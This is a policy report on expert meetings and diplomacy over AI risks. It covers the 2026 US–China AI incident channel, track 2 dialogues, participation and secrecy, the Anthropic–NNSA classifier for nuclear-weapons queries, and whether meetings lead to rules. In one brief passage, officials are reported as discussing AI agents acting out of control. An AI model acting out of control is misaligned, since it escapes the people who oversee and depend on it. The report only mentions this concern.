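After the September summit in Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The Arabic-language news site Arab48 pointed out that the White House did not specify which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident would require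 its use.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal in development. The governments had also promised to exchange views again by the end of that month, but published accounts do not show whether they did.

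| Experts' proposal | Closest step by the governments |
|---|---|
| Red lines around nuclear command systems | None announced |
| A shared definition of meaningful human control | A planned exchange of practices for keeping "human judgment" in command |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | A channel for serious AI incidents, with no military role specified |

*The proposals of September 2026 and what the two governments had announced by mid-November.*

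The channel resembles the hotline Jiang proposed, but his proposal cannot have been its origin, since officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May. Other institutes had suggested something similar, including IAPS in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Those concerns overlap with the experts' work, but that summer's incidents had already brought them to officials' attention.

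The experts are more likely to influence the details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Fictional crises like those Schneider designed would be an easy way to test such thresholds. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that in both countries the people who best understand AI models often lack the authority to act, so good advice may still reach people who can't act on it.

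### The suspicion that talks are a way to slow the other side

Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They have some reason to, since the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to discuss safety. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. A limit on new models can raise both fears, since it could keep the trailing country from catching up or stop the leader while its rival quietly continued.

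Some American participants also assume that Chinese intelligence collects information on them at every meeting. One told DefenseScoop that he welcomed this, because the group's ideas would reach Beijing faster through intelligence channels. His argument applies to ideas about safety, but presumably not to information about how an American weapon performs.

These suspicions are a much bigger obstacle to limits on AI development than to an incident channel. A government that reports an accident gives up some secrecy but can keep building models. Exchanging methods for testing models, which Bessent also wants, is harder because a detailed test can reveal what a model can do.

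Terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons may be easier to discuss, since neither government gains if a third party acquires a weapon. Edelman said that Chinese counterparts share this worry, but he was unsure whether Trump and Xi could take up something so sensitive. The published announcements of the dialogue mention only general risks and benefits, not biological weapons.

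## Who takes part, who is left out, and how freely can they talk?

The guest list largely determines what people at a meeting can safely discuss. American experts will leave some things unsaid if they expect Chinese intelligence to follow the meeting. If the organisers invite no Chinese experts, the Americans can say more to each other but have to guess how Beijing would react. Most organisers face some version of this choice.

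### Who was in the room

Complete attendance lists are rare. The programme CNS published for the April 2026 Asilomar conference lists 42 of the more than 100 attendees. Sixteen of the 42 worked for CNS or its parent institute in Monterey. Two came from frontier AI developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two from American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The programme describes four speakers as former American officials, one of whom now works for OpenAI. It lists nobody then serving in an American government department, and the only serving diplomat listed was Swiss.

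Seven of the 42 worked for organisations based outside the United States, in Britain, Switzerland, Austria and South Korea. None came from an institution in China, Russia, India, Africa or Latin America. The session on international perspectives ran at the same time as the forum for students and early-career staff.

The statement that NTI's forum issued in July 2025 has a wider range of signatories. At least 11 of the 43 worked at institutions in Asia or Africa. But they could sign without getting a visa, paying air fare or debating each other in person, so the list is weaker evidence of an international discussion than a conference with the same people would be.

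| Meeting or text | People counted | From frontier AI developers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designers' commitments, by April 2025 | 186 signatories | At least 2 | 28 countries among the first 154 |
| Munich exercise, February 2025 | 14 participants | 0 | Includes two Chinese experts |
| Statement of NTI's forum, July 2025 | 43 signatories | 1 | At least 11 at institutions in Asia or Africa |
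| Asilomar, April 2026 | 42 people on the programme | 2 | One at an institution in Asia, none in Africa |

*Counts from published programmes and lists of names.*

Few people from AI developers appear on any of these lists, although a main reason for holding such meetings is to bring them together with weapons experts. More of them may have been in the audience at Asilomar. People from three leading developers attended the July 2026 assembly near Rome, but it had more than 200 participants.

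The presence of legal experts, early-career people and campaigners varies between meetings. According to INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025), the INHR dialogue drew on both legal and military expertise for its recommendations. The 2025 summit on biotechnology at Asilomar set aside about 60 places for early-career people. Campaigners are few at most of the specialist meetings, but the Future of Life Institute is an exception. It ran the 2017 Asilomar conference and co-hosted the Washington roundtables of 2025 and 2026, and one of its staff chaired a panel at Asilomar in April 2026.

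Much of the money is private. Two foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and the vaccine funder CEPI supported the National Academy of Medicine's workshop. George C. Lee II paid for the April 2026 conference and seems to have spoken there too. CNS thanks him for "generous support" but does not say how much he gave or whether he influenced the programme. Nothing suggests he shaped the principles, and funding from an individual probably creates a smaller conflict of interest than funding from an AI company would. Organisers could remove most of the doubt by publishing the amount and terms of his gift.

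### The case for a wider circle

The Asilomar organisers want a wider range of participants, partly for legitimacy. Shaw and colleagues expect a narrow group to reproduce the inequalities that have long weakened nuclear and biological governance. They also say that people affected by new rules should help to shape them. Under managed access, for example, a scientist at a little-known university may lose the use of a tool because of criteria written by people at famous universities.

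People outside rich countries also know things that the usual participants do not. One signatory of the NTI statement, Oyewale Tomori, works at a Nigerian centre that studies the genomes of infectious diseases. If an engineered virus first appeared in West Africa, local laboratories like his would have to recognise that it was unusual. Their staff could tell the designers of a warning system which samples they can test and how quickly they can send the results.

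Wider participation also changes which questions are discussed. Margaret Karembu, who directs ISAAA AfriCenter, a Kenyan organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, was one of the few Africans at the 2025 summit. She reports that participants in the AI discussion wanted to know who would develop, own and control the next generation of biological models. Another group discussed how poorer countries could gain fair access to biotechnology and a say in its future. Karembu has a professional interest in wider use of biotechnology, but a meeting of weapons specialists could easily miss these questions.

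An organiser with two days has to decide how much of the programme to give to fair access and how much to preventing an attack. An invitation does not guarantee influence. One participant complained that people from poorer countries had no part in organising the 2025 working groups, although Karembu chaired one of the discussions.

### The case for a small table

James Lewis, a former American diplomat, thinks that including more participants makes an international agreement on AI less likely (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). He writes that governments must share a sense of the danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, agree that it calls for action, and limit who takes part.

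Lewis thinks the United Nations is too diffuse a place to begin. He expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to join any talks between the United States and China, and each addition to make agreement harder. He also opposes treating business leaders as the equals of states, because "non-governmental participation risks turning negotiations into seminars". He thinks only the leaders of the major nuclear powers can make an agreement work, and that one without China would have limited value.

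He is not confident that even a small group would succeed. In late August 2026 he wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. He says that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Less than a month after he wrote this, the American and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel. The announcement weakens his claim that China was unwilling to talk, but supports his view that two governments can move faster than many.

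The failed NPT conferences, where any of 191 members can block a text, also support Lewis's argument. But he is writing about negotiations, and he evidently sees some value in seminars. He has advised four United Nations expert groups on information security and led a long-running track 2 dialogue with a Chinese institute, according to a Federalist Society biography.

### Exploring a problem and bargaining over it

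Lewis and the Asilomar organisers are mostly talking about different stages. A calculation with invented figures shows why the number of participants matters differently at each stage.

A larger group is less likely to agree on a text that any member can veto, but more likely to find a flaw that any member might spot. If every government at a negotiation must accept the text, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, two governments would agree 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), five would agree 59% of the time, and 20 only 12% of the time. If experts are looking for a flaw in a proposed safeguard, and each independently has a 10% chance of spotting it, two experts would find it 19% of the time, five 41% of the time, and 20 would find it 88% of the time.

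The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is not quite true in either case. Governments can trade concessions, so a large negotiation is more likely to succeed than the calculation implies. Experts with the same training tend to miss the same flaws, so 20 similar people would find fewer than calculated. This is a reason to prefer a varied group to one that is merely large.

Exploring a problem and negotiating remedies can't be separated completely. The experts who explore the problem usually decide which remedies look reasonable, so the negotiating governments may never consider the one that a country absent from the expert discussions would have preferred. Negotiators also need some people who are not officials. They cannot write a sensible threshold for testing models without advice from developers, who can give it without having a vote.

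The 1963 test ban treaty suggests one way to combine the two approaches. Three governments negotiated it and then opened it to others. Governments that joined later had to accept wording they had not written. This is tolerable when everyone has the same obligations, but it causes more resentment when a treaty gives some members special rights, as the NPT does.

### Why people hold back

Even a well-chosen group may be unable to discuss what matters most, partly because of information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. A participant might know exactly how a safeguard fails. Describing the failure would help people repair it, but it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Biologists usually have no legal rule for what is safe to share, so cautious people may withhold information that defenders need, and careless people may reveal too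 much.

Secrecy rules are much stricter for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. This makes chatbots hard to test, because someone has to judge whether their answers about weapons are correct. The scientists best able to judge may be barred from telling the company, since even confirming an answer could reveal a secret. Former officials can speak more freely about policy than serving ones, but are bound by the same secrecy rules.

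Companies also have trade secrets, such as how they trained a model or what an unreleased one can do. At Asilomar in April 2026, an OpenAI employee discussing a new model would have been speaking in front of a competitor and an investment banker. A company can waive this secrecy, unlike nuclear secrecy. But it can also cite trade secrets to hide an embarrassing test result, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Herzog and colleagues write that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models, which gives it a motive to keep evidence for restrictions private.

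These limits on discussion often conflict with including a wide range of people. No organiser could hold a classified discussion with Chinese experts and students in the audience. The Asilomar programme lists no closed session, and with such a mixed group, participants must have kept to material that was already fairly safe to share.

### What each arrangement protects

Many expert meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. A company employee can then admit that a test went badly without being named in the press. The rule doesn't keep the information itself secret, so it can't protect hazardous details or state secrets. It also works poorly in small groups. The report on the Munich exercise names its participants, so a reader could probably guess that an unattributed remark about the cost of screening came from the two who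 worked for a DNA manufacturer.

In a vetted session, the organisers check everyone's identity and reason for attending, and may ban phones and notes. Participants can then discuss a specific weakness that is not classified but would be unwise to publish. Organisers will find it easiest to trust people they already know, so vetting tends to favour the institutions that already dominate the invitation lists.

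Organisers can also publish a summary that leaves out the details. CGSR (2026), which summarises a biosecurity workshop held by a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, says that both the challenges and the opportunities seem to have grown since the centre's last such workshop two years earlier. It also says that participants had become more aware of the uncertainties about threats they once thought they understood. An official can learn from this how opinion is shifting, but can't judge whether the participants were right without knowing what changed their minds.

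A government testing partnership allows the frankest discussion, because officials with security clearances can examine a company's model themselves. In November 2024 the US government formed a task force to test models for nuclear, biological and other dangers, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They can share knowledge with each other that they could not discuss at a public conference, but foreign experts and independent critics are left out.

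### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

The best-documented partnership on nuclear risks, between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), began in April 2024. The NNSA is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against proliferation. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, saying the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such tests.

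The agency could not show the company classified information, and the company could not show the agency its users' conversations. Anthropic describes cooperating under these restrictions as harder than the technical work.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the secrecy level low enough so that it could share the list with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones.

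Anthropic generated artificial conversations to test the classifier without using real ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, then Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process. This let the government correct the company's work without revealing the secret information behind its corrections.

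In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all queries correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of worrying queries it missed, which made up 3.8% of all queries, so nearly three quarters of the test queries must have been worrying (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If the test had about 300 queries, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags as many as 3 or 4% of harmless queries could plausibly have raised no false alarms on those 80. Real users' questions about nuclear subjects are nearly all innocent, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that most alarms were false.

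The classifier produced some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's testers, who did not know that the company had switched it on. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations, but its August 2025 announcement gave no error rates for them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that a company can struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

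The partnership between Anthropic and NNSA turned secret expertise into a working safeguard, which a conference could not have done. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. But outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. Critics can't read the list of warning signs, because publishing it would also reveal it to would-be proliferators, and the published scores come from the company that built the tool. Those scores are more credible than they would be from the company alone, because NNSA helped check the labels.

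The arrangement was also vulnerable to politics. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its use of the technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

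Relations have since improved. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists two federal announcements from October 2026: a $150 million commitment to a government science programme and a discount for government customers. Neither shows whether the nuclear testing continued. The end of a secret testing programme may go unnoticed, unlike the cancellation of a public conference.

### More candour, less scrutiny

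| Arrangement | What people can discuss | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Open conference | Published research and official positions | Nearly everything |
| Chatham House Rule | Doubts, mistakes and tentative ideas | The arguments, but not who made them |
| Vetted session | Specific weaknesses that are not classified | Usually a general summary |
| Classified testing | Weapons information and unreleased models | Whatever the partners choose to release |

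*How the usual arrangements trade candour against scrutiny.*

The meetings where participants can talk most freely are the hardest for outsiders to check. This matters most when the participants have an interest in the conclusion. For example, a company and an agency that have worked together for a year would both like to report success, and nobody else has seen the evidence.

Organisers can reduce the problem without revealing anything dangerous by publishing who attended, who paid, which question the participants considered and how many disagreed with the answer. A testing partnership can state how many queries it used and what share were harmless, and let an outside specialist with a security clearance repeat the test. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture as part of its commitment to place evaluators inside Anthropic. These evaluators could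 see far more than a conference participant. But a business partner is not an obvious choice for an independent check, and judging answers about nuclear weapons would still require people with clearances.

Delaying disclosure can also help. The journalists at Asilomar in 1975 agreed to wait a few days before publishing. The American minutes of the 1967 Moscow meeting stayed private for much longer, and historians now use them to check participants' later claims. Organisers of today's private meetings could keep a full record and set a date for releasing it, withholding only what would still be dangerous.

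## What makes a meeting lead to rules or changed practice?

Few meetings leave a full public record, so researchers usually have to reconstruct how much a meeting contributed to a later decision. They have a plausible theory of why governments listen to experts and some careful case studies, but they cannot reliably predict which meetings will matter. The meetings in this history that changed rules did so when an organisation with power already wanted advice.

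### Why governments turn to experts

The most influential theory comes from Haas (1992), *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a policy problem who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to see adopted.

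Such a group gains influence when leaders are unsure which policy would serve their own interests, as they may be when facing a new technical problem or recovering from a crisis. Experts can explain the likely results of each option and what the country stands to gain or lose. They can also narrow the leaders' choice by dismissing some options as unworkable. If they later take posts in ministries or international bodies, their influence may outlast the crisis.

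Haas recognised that leaders also have less admirable reasons for consulting experts. Some want support for a decision they have already made, or someone to blame if it goes wrong. Expert agreement doesn't always lead to cooperation. Talks on international commodity agreements collapsed after new research indicated that not all the countries would gain from cooperating.

By this definition, the people who meet about AI and biology are only partly an epistemic community. They want to prevent a catastrophe, and many favour the same safeguards. But they disagree about how much AI helps a novice, and about whether a demonstration, a test score or a laboratory trial should settle it. Haas also expected members of such a community, unlike those of an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, which would be difficult for a company's employee or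 a campaigner.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had examined single cases, usually of scientists. She proposed that epistemic communities have more influence when they are more cohesive, and that they can persuade companies and other organisations as well as governments. Her point about companies matters for AI because a developer can change its practice without waiting for a law.

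### Nuclear arms control as a test of the theory

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler applied the theory to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on experts' theories and models of how one might start. He argued that a group of American experts developed the main ideas and the American government then used them as its basis for negotiation. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. He compared this to evolution, because governments select a few of many ideas, keep them and pass them on.

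Adler found that the experts were several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. This is some evidence against Cross's later proposal about cohesion, since a divided group apparently had a large effect. Agreement on one central point may be enough for a group to have such an effect.

His account also gives less credit than Matthew Evangelista's to private meetings between American and Soviet scientists. If the American government carried the ideas to Moscow, those meetings mattered less. To decide between the accounts, a historian would need to know when Soviet leaders first heard the argument against missile defence, and from whom. The Soviet agenda for the private meeting of December 1967, almost two years before official talks began, already included keeping such defences "thin". So the idea had reached Moscow by then, but Soviet specialists could have read it in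 American journals rather than heard it at the meetings.

### What studies of track 2 diplomacy have found

Researchers on track 2 diplomacy call the movement of a dialogue's results into official policy "transfer." According to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), transfer usually involves ideas, but it sometimes involves people, when a participant later joins the government.

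In *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review written for the United States Institute of Peace, which funds such dialogues, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) found that most dialogues seem to improve how participants think and feel about the other side. Studies disagree about whether the change lasts, and some suggest that it reverses after people go home, especially if the conflict continues. Few researchers have used randomised experiments. The evidence on whether dialogues affect policy is weaker, because most of it comes from single case studies.

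*Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) is an exception. It compares four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The conflict and the type of dialogue were much the same in all four, so neither can easily explain why some had more influence than others. Fisher and his co-authors summarise the results as showing that ideas had less influence when they reached only one of the two governments, or when decision makers would not push for them in negotiations. American mediators helped by taking some of the ideas into the official talks.

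An American–Chinese dialogue could have the same one-sided result, with ideas reaching Washington but not Beijing.

Fisher and colleagues also describe a dilemma that Herman Kraft identified in studying influential participants. People close to officials have better information and are more likely to be heard, but this closeness also discourages critical thinking. David Capie found that in Southeast Asia transfer was most likely in periods of change, when decision makers were looking for new ideas. His finding fits Haas's theory well and may help explain why Washington and Beijing took up an emergency channel for AI in 2026, after a new model had alarmed both governments.

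The review covers violent conflicts between groups with different identities, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Physicists discussing missile defence have less personal hostility to overcome, so the findings about empathy and prejudice may not apply to them, though the findings about access to officials probably do.

### Why effects are hard to show

The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) explains why drug trials, in which some patients get the drug and others don't, are a poor model for studying diplomacy. Few practitioners believe that violent conflicts resemble an infectious disease with a single cause and a few treatments that work everywhere. The 1963 test ban followed the scientists' meetings, but also a nuclear crisis, public protest over fallout and years of official talks, and there is no way to test what would have happened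 without any one of them.

Researchers can't assign meetings at random. Governments are more likely to let their scientists travel when relations are already improving, and improving relations also make a treaty more likely. Organisers also often choose subjects that officials are already working on. A researcher who counted treaties after meetings would therefore give the meetings too much credit.

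The people who know most about a meeting usually have a stake in its success. Organisers need funding for the next one, and participants like to think their time was well spent. Outsiders often cannot check what they say because many dialogues are confidential (Jones 2021, *Best Practices in Track Two Diplomacy*). Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* is unusually frank for a funder in calling much public discussion of these dialogues "extremely fuzzy" about how trust between participants would change what states do. It does not claim to prove that the dialogues work.

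Sponsors also want to measure different things, from value for money to the effect on a conflict. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* therefore rejects a standard test and proposes a "Reflective Practice Model" that records a dialogue's effects at several points in time. Organisers can use it to see whether participants' views are changing, but not what would have happened without the dialogue.

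Haas suggested comparing countries where a group of experts was active with countries where it was not, and looking at policy before, during and after its work. The 2025 biotechnology summit at Asilomar allows a rough comparison of this kind. Its organisers applied the same publication rule to mirror life and to AI, but only mirror life drew a broad call for a halt, so the rule cannot explain the difference. Preparation or the subject might explain it, but two cases are not enough to separate their effects.

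### Checking each link in the chain

Historians and political scientists often use process tracing, which means breaking a claim of influence into steps and looking for evidence of each. For an expert meeting, a researcher would need to show that:

- The idea came from the meeting, or became more persuasive there. Dated minutes can show this, together with earlier official papers in which the idea is missing.
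- Participants took it home. Trip reports and letters are useful, as are accounts by people who spoke to a participant before and after.
- Someone with authority heard it. Briefing papers and appointment diaries are the best evidence.
- That person acted on it. Successive drafts of a rule can show when the wording changed, and notes from the time may give the reason.
- Other causes would probably not have produced the same decision. The researcher has to look for rival explanations as seriously as for the favoured one.

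When judging whether a meeting led to a rule, the quality of the evidence matters more than the amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a meeting shaped a rule. She then confirms that the rule came after the meeting. That must be true if the meeting shaped the rule, but suppose there is also a 70% chance of the rule coming after the meeting if the meeting did not shape it. Her estimate rises only to about 26%, which is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7).

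Suppose she then looks for a drafting memo that credits the meeting. If she would find one in 30% of cases where the meeting had real influence and 1% of cases where it didn't, finding one raises her estimate of the chance that it had influence from 20% to 88%. Not finding one lowers the estimate only to 15%, because such memos seldom survive. For the same reason, gaps in the Soviet archives are only weak evidence against Pugwash's influence.

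The evidence that a meeting led to rules is most complete for the 1975 Asilomar conference, because an NIH committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the next day. The idea of unmanned seismic stations reached Khrushchev in 1962, but the American and Soviet governments never acted on it. No published evidence shows that the American and Chinese experts' work on human control of nuclear weapons reached Biden or Xi.

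### Do AI companies keep their promises?

A company's promise should be easier to trace than a government's decision because the company controls its own work. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company against a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only the company's public disclosures.

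OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so the lowest scores may understate what they do. Scores can also be too high, because a company may claim more than it does. The scores are from 2025, and practices may have changed since.

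The White House commitments came from a government rather than an expert meeting, but they show that any promise is weak if it doesn't specify what the signatory must disclose. The protein designers' 2024 pledge doesn't specify this either.

### The meetings compared

| Meeting or series | Who adopted the text | Whom it addresses | Deadline | Follow-up body | Strongest traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
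| Pugwash talks on missile defence, 1960s | No common text | Governments, through participants | No | The conferences and a smaller study group | Some Soviet scientists changed their minds; a disputed share in the 1972 treaty |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Participants, by vote | Biologists and those overseeing them | No | NIH advisory committee | NIH guidelines of 1976 |
| Asilomar, 2017 | At least 90% of those surveyed | AI researchers, developers and states | No | None | A supportive California resolution without legal duties |
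| Protein designers, 2023–24 | Individual signatories | Themselves | No | None, but one later workshop | The workshop of January 2025 |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | Members, informally | Both governments | No | The dialogue itself | Unproven influence on the 2024 statement on human control |
| Asilomar, 2025 | At least 30 people for each statement | Varies by statement | No | None for the summit as a whole | More support for an earlier warning about mirror life |
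| Workshops in Paris and Washington, 2025 | Organisers, after discussion | Mostly governments | No | Later workshops by some of the organisers | No government decision traced to them |
| Asilomar, 2026 | The organisers' secretariat | Developers, inspectors and states | No | Asilomar Process | Research and a second conference planned for 2027 |
| Nobel assembly near Rome, 2026 | Participants | Governments, companies and the public | Asks states to agree one for disarmament | None known | None yet |

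*Main expert meetings and the effects that published evidence supports.*

Even the most successful meetings had no deadlines, so deadlines do not explain why some meetings had more influence than others. Whether participants voted on a text also explains little. The biologists did and the physicists had no text, yet both groups have a better claim to influence than any later meeting. The recent meetings have also had much less time to have an effect.

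### Testing five conditions

Five features might make a meeting more effective: a narrow question, participants who control the practice, a named recipient for the result, repeated meetings, and a funder or regulator able to enforce the result. The table has nine cases, but five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways. The table can therefore show that a feature is unnecessary or insufficient, but not how much each one contributes.

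Meetings on a narrow question have the best record of leading to rules or changed practice. The 1975 conference kept to laboratory safety, and the physicists argued about one kind of weapon. The 2017 and 2026 principles and the Rome Declaration covered far more and have changed less. But the seismic stations were an even narrower subject, and that effort failed.

The wording of a ban can also be too narrow. Lamberth and Scharre recall in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas delivered in projectiles, and Germany released it from canisters. The later ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting weapons designed to blind, whatever their technical details.

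The biologists succeeded much faster because they could stop their own experiments. Such control over the practice was not essential, since the physicists could not halt a missile programme and still seem to have had some influence. It is also not enough, judging by the companies' scores on the White House commitments.

Addressing a request to a specific organisation helps if that organisation is willing to act. In 1974 the biologists asked the NIH for an advisory committee and got one. In June 2026 the signatories of the letter on DNA screening asked Congress for a law, but Congress had not passed one by mid-November. When a text is addressed to developers, inspectors and heads of state at once, each can easily wait for the others to act.

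Repeated meetings seem to matter most when participants have to persuade a rival. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet scientists, became more sympathetic to the American case only after several conversations. The biologists needed only a small conference and a large one two years later. The American and Chinese experts had held 14 rounds by June 2026 without a visible result, so repeated meetings do not guarantee one.

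The clearest difference between the NIH guidelines and the later voluntary texts is that the guidelines were enforced. But the scientists who paused research in 1974 and the companies that later followed the guidelines did so without enforcement, perhaps because they were easy to watch and feared a public backlash.

States keep agreements with each other mainly because they fear retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states keep it. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Retaliation also makes agreements fragile when states can break them by accident. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the mutual restraint on bombing cities collapsed. A promise not to attack nuclear command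 systems with AI could fail in the same way if a program malfunctioned.

An enforcer must also be able to detect a violation. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that AI has no comparable test, because methods for explaining what happens inside a model are not yet reliable enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive.

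DNA screening in the United States fits the five conditions. The question was narrow, the protein designers controlled their own purchases, and a federal funder later imposed a similar rule with penalties. But that rule had older and stronger causes than the designers' meeting, so using the conditions as a simple checklist would overstate the meeting's influence.

The five conditions also leave out timing. The NIH needed rules in 1975 because the experiments were about to resume, and by the late 1960s the Soviet and US governments had their own reasons to limit missile defences. As Haas would expect, the experts had most influence when someone in power was already looking for an answer. Organisers cannot create that demand by themselves, but before the meeting they can ask an agency or a company which decision it has to make and by when.
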